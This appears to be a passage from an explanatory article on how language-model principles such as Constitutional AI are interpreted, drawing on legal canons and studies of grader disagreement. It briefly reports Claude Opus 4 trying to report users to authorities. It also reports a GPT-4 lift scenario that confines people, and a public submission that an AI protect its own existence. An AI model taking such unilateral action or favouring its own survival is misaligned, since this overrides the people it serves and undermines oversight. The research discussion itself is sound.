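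Any of these approaches could allow the memorial truck, but the court's reasons would affect later cases. Suppose the patriots then ask to drive a second truck through the park once a year in a memorial parade. They would have a weak case if the court allowed the first truck because it would stand silently on a pedestal, but a stronger one if the court allowed it because the city has a tradition of honouring its war dead. The council can rewrite the rule if it dislikes the result, but the new wording will also have to cover vehicles and occasions the council hasn't thought of.

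## Written principles for language models and who interprets them

Companies that train language models write general rules, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", but much of the interpretation happens during training, where the only record of a decision is usually which of two replies was judged better. A court that interprets a city council's park rule, by contrast, has to give reasons for its decisions.

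*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A couple asked for the lobby, unaware that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside. When the user later said that some time had passed, GPT-4 let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good. The law didn't change, but it doesn't specify how to weigh confinement against infection.

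### From a principle to an answer

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a birthday cake recipe for twelve people. The assistant could give a recipe with butter and walnuts, or it could ask whether any guests have allergies.

One principle directly relevant to this choice is that the model should "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". He and colleagues adapted it from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in 2023. The principle allows the recipe if it covers only claims about the user, but counts against it if it also covers assumptions such as that everyone at the party can eat nuts.

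Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training models on such principles, has two phases. In the first, a model writes a reply, a second copy criticises it using one randomly chosen principle, and the model revises it. After several rounds with different principles, developers fine-tune a model on the revised replies. In the second phase, that model writes pairs of replies, and a grading model judges which one better follows a randomly chosen principle. These judgments guide reinforcement learning, as human annotators' choices do in standard RLHF.

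Somebody or something has room for discretion at every step:

| Who | What is left open | In the recipe example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which principles to include, how to word them and who applies them | Whether to discourage assumptions at all |
| Human annotator | Which of two replies is better, often with little instruction | Whether a question is more useful than a recipe |
| Grading model | Which reply better follows the chosen principle | Whether walnuts count as an assumption |
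| Trained model | What to write in a new conversation | Whether to ask, mention the nuts or just give the recipe |
| User | What to do with the reply | Whether to bake the cake or ask for another recipe |

The random choice of principles also settles conflicts between them. Suppose the principle about assumptions favours the question, while two principles about helpfulness favour the recipe. If each principle is equally likely to be chosen and the grading model always follows the chosen one, the recipe wins two thirds of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the recipe higher by ln 2 (about 0.69). Adding a third principle about helpfulness raises the difference to ln 3 (about 1.10), even if it only repeats the other two. A developer can therefore give a value more weight by including it in more principles.

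Human annotators may not apply written principles at all. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it largely let workers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful when it collected an early preference dataset. OpenAI chose its annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. In both cases, the developer influenced the labels through its choice of people and instructions.

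### How often the principles settle the matter

Buyl and colleagues measured how much a list of principles leaves to whoever applies it. They used two public collections of human judgments about pairs of replies, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. Their 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic asked members of the public what rules an AI should follow. GPT-4o compared each pair of replies under one principle at a time, and could answer that neither reply was better. The results put every pair into one of three groups:

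- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different replies.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either reply.

For example, "take an aspirin" may do better on helpfulness and "see a doctor" on referring people to experts, which is a conflict.

The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Annotators still have to decide when there is conflict or indifference. Adding principles can reduce indifference but is likely to create more conflict. Making the principles more specific can reduce conflict, but more pairs may then fall outside all of them.

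Buyl and colleagues then compared how often people and models went against a consensus. They also used the conflicts to work out how each ranked the principles, much as chess ratings rank players by who beats whom. The last two columns show the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order from the human annotators. A random ranking would average 50%.

| Who judged | Against consensus, HH-RLHF | Against consensus, PKU | Ranked differently, HH-RLHF | Ranked differently, PKU |
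|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model trained on their choices (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

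The reward model learned a ranking close to the annotators', but training Llama-3 with it didn't bring Llama-3 any closer to the annotators. Mistral-7B, another small model, didn't get closer either. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. But the figures do show that a reward model can reflect people's priorities without making the language model trained with it reflect them any better.

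In the HH-RLHF data, no principle prevailed in every conflict, but people most often sided with principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This fits their task of judging harmlessness.

Buyl and colleagues call a judgment that goes against consensus "arbitrary". The word is too strong for the human annotators, who were not instructed to apply the 21 principles. An annotator who rejected the favoured reply may have noticed something the principles leave out. The consensus also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle, which explains why GPT-4o almost never opposed it. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a reply "rejects cruelty" can take discretion. Their measurement of how much interpretation the principles require therefore already includes a good deal of interpretation by GPT-4o.

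### Choices that fixed answers don't show

In an article connecting Gadamer to AI principles, Razeghi argues that gaps are a normal part of applying any general principle. Even a clear principle can leave open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how much weight it has against others. Adding more principles doesn't remove the need for interpretation, since someone has to apply the new ones too. When an annotator labels one reply as better, the label doesn't show how they interpreted the principle.

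This affects how developers should test models. Many tests show a model two prewritten replies and record which one it prefers. In use, the model receives only the user's message and must write its own reply. It can apply a principle by asking a question, refusing, or answering with a warning, and a fixed pair of replies may include none of these.

Razeghi expresses the difference as a limit on how far two average losses can be apart:

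|loss on the model's replies − loss on fixed replies| ≤ 2 · L · TV

Here L is the largest possible loss for a reply. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each reply's probabilities in the two settings.

Suppose that in a test about the birthday cake, half the replies are recipes that don't mention nuts and half ask about allergies. In use, 90% of the replies are these recipes and 10% ask about allergies. If the recipes have a loss of 1 and the questions have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.5 in the test and 0.9 in use. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so the formula allows a difference of up to 0.8. The actual difference is 0.4, which is the most it could be at this distance when losses run from 0 to 1, so Razeghi's limit is twice as high as it needs to be.

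The formula also simplifies these tests. Its loss on fixed replies would be the same for every model, while a real test at least records which reply the model prefers. Even so, a model could prefer the question whenever it sees both replies and still never ask one itself. The same limit applies to the study by Buyl and colleagues, which asked language models to judge fixed pairs. Its results show how those models grade replies, but the models might follow different priorities when writing their own.

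The difference can grow over a long conversation. If the assistant decides early on that the cake is for a children's party, its later replies will build on that reading. A test made up of separate pairs would not show this.

### Five models reading the same rules

To measure how differently models interpret a rule, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as direct rules. They then had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judge whether replies in real chat logs complied with each rule.

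For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. This measure is sensitive because a single model with an unusual reading is enough to count as disagreement.

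He and colleagues also used entropy, which takes account of how evenly the judgments split. If a share p of the judgments are "yes", the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Courts limit this kind of spread with canons of interpretation, general guidelines for reading legal texts. He and his colleagues turned these into 12 instructions for the models. One was to read a rule narrowly, by its text, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. The other ten came from more specific canons, such as the canon against adding cases that a text leaves out. In each test, all five models received the same instruction.

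They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, including the one about assumptions. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models weren't told how to read it. The benefit depended on the rule, with many of the canons helping with the rule about assumptions but only a few helping with the rule about humanity's benefit.

Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. Their reading of a rule about minimising existential risks was entirely broad, but most read a rule against toxic, racist and sexist content narrowly. Replacing the grading model could therefore change what a constitution requires, even if its text stays the same.

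Allowing fewer readings of a rule can raise entropy, although He and colleagues reason that it can only reduce entropy or leave it unchanged. If 11 of 12 readings give "yes" and one gives "no", the entropy is 0.41. If a developer then allows only two readings, one "yes" and one "no", it rises to 1. The improvement is an experimental result that developers would need to check for each rule, and He and colleagues found that some canons didn't help.

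### What clearer wording achieved

Developers can also rewrite the rule. He and colleagues tested this with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each reply 12 times, once under each canon. A smaller model suggested new wordings, and the researchers kept the ones that produced the least disagreement. In another version, they used reinforcement learning to train the smaller model to reduce disagreement without changing too much of the rule's text.

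The best rewordings reduced average entropy sharply in 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting:

| Subject of the rule | Original | Reworded | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose them | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | Respect them | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
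| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect the right | Include nothing that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise them | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three changes replace a duty to act with a ban. This probably explains much of their effect, because most conversations have nothing to do with the rule. A cake recipe doesn't "discourage and oppose" torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original rule. Readers have little to disagree about under the new rule, because the recipe clearly doesn't promote torture.

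But a neutral description of a medieval torture device would satisfy the new rule and might break the old one. He and colleagues use the torture rule to illustrate how rewording can change a rule's meaning, although most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in the versions they chose. They also acknowledge that readers may agree on a meaning the rule's author didn't intend.

The experiment also doesn't show that different models would agree on the new wording. The equality rule was the most stable of the 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B judged it under the various canons, with entropy never rising above 0.029. Yet it was also one of the two rules that most often divided the five models, so their disagreement must come mostly from something other than the choice of canon. Perhaps they differ on whether a reply about an unrelated subject can "clearly recognize" equality.

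### Room for judgment or predictable rules

The most stable rules for a single model were mostly narrow bans, such as those on threats, insults and medical advice. None of these had an entropy above 0.044, compared with 0.536 for the rule about minimising existential risks. Narrow rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and violations easier for outsiders to point out.

Vague principles can lead to behaviour that nobody requested. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected something "egregiously immoral". He et al. suggest that a principle such as choosing what is "less risky for humanity in the long run" could encourage this kind of intervention, but note that a causal link is hard to establish.

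Narrow bans have problems too, since a strict ban on medical advice gives every model the same reason not to help if the host of the birthday party asks whether the cake is suitable for a guest with diabetes. Broader language can also help lawmakers agree on a general aim when they disagree about the details.

Open wording also leaves room for the public participation that Stanczak and colleagues favour. In Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Some statements contradicted each other, and one said the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The developers had to filter out some statements and turn the rest into instructions for comparing replies. The participants therefore influenced the principles, but the developers kept considerable discretion.

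He and colleagues argue that the value of open-ended rules depends on the institutions that apply them. Courts have binding precedents, appeals, and a hierarchy of laws. The ranked authority levels in OpenAI's Model Spec resemble that hierarchy. A developer can correct a bad reading by retraining the model, so it has the final say on how to interpret the principles. A user can correct a reply in one conversation but has no equivalent of an appeal that would change how the model treats everyone else.

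A court's reading of a law develops one case at a time, so other courts have a chance to review it. But Buyl and colleagues point out that a model can repeat the same reading across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases it. They recommend that developers record where annotators used discretion and why, report measures of that discretion alongside each model, and provide for human review.

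Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, focuses instead on the person who receives the answer. The article proposes that people treat a model's output as a candidate reading and keep responsibility for the final judgment. If a park official asks whether the memorial truck is allowed, the model should give more than one defensible answer, with the assumptions behind each and the passages that support it. This would make the model's discretion visible. The proposal works only if people check the answers, but Razeghi cites research showing that they often accept automated advice without checking it. The article is conceptual and doesn't test whether showing several readings would lead people to check more.

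The case for fixed rules is strongest when a mistake may be hard to undo, such as sending a cake to the wrong Anna. Ordinary conversation leaves more room for judgment. If a model points out that a recipe contains walnuts and offers a version without them, it comes close to satisfying the principle about assumptions on either reading. It also leaves the decision to the host, the only one who can find out what the guests can eat.
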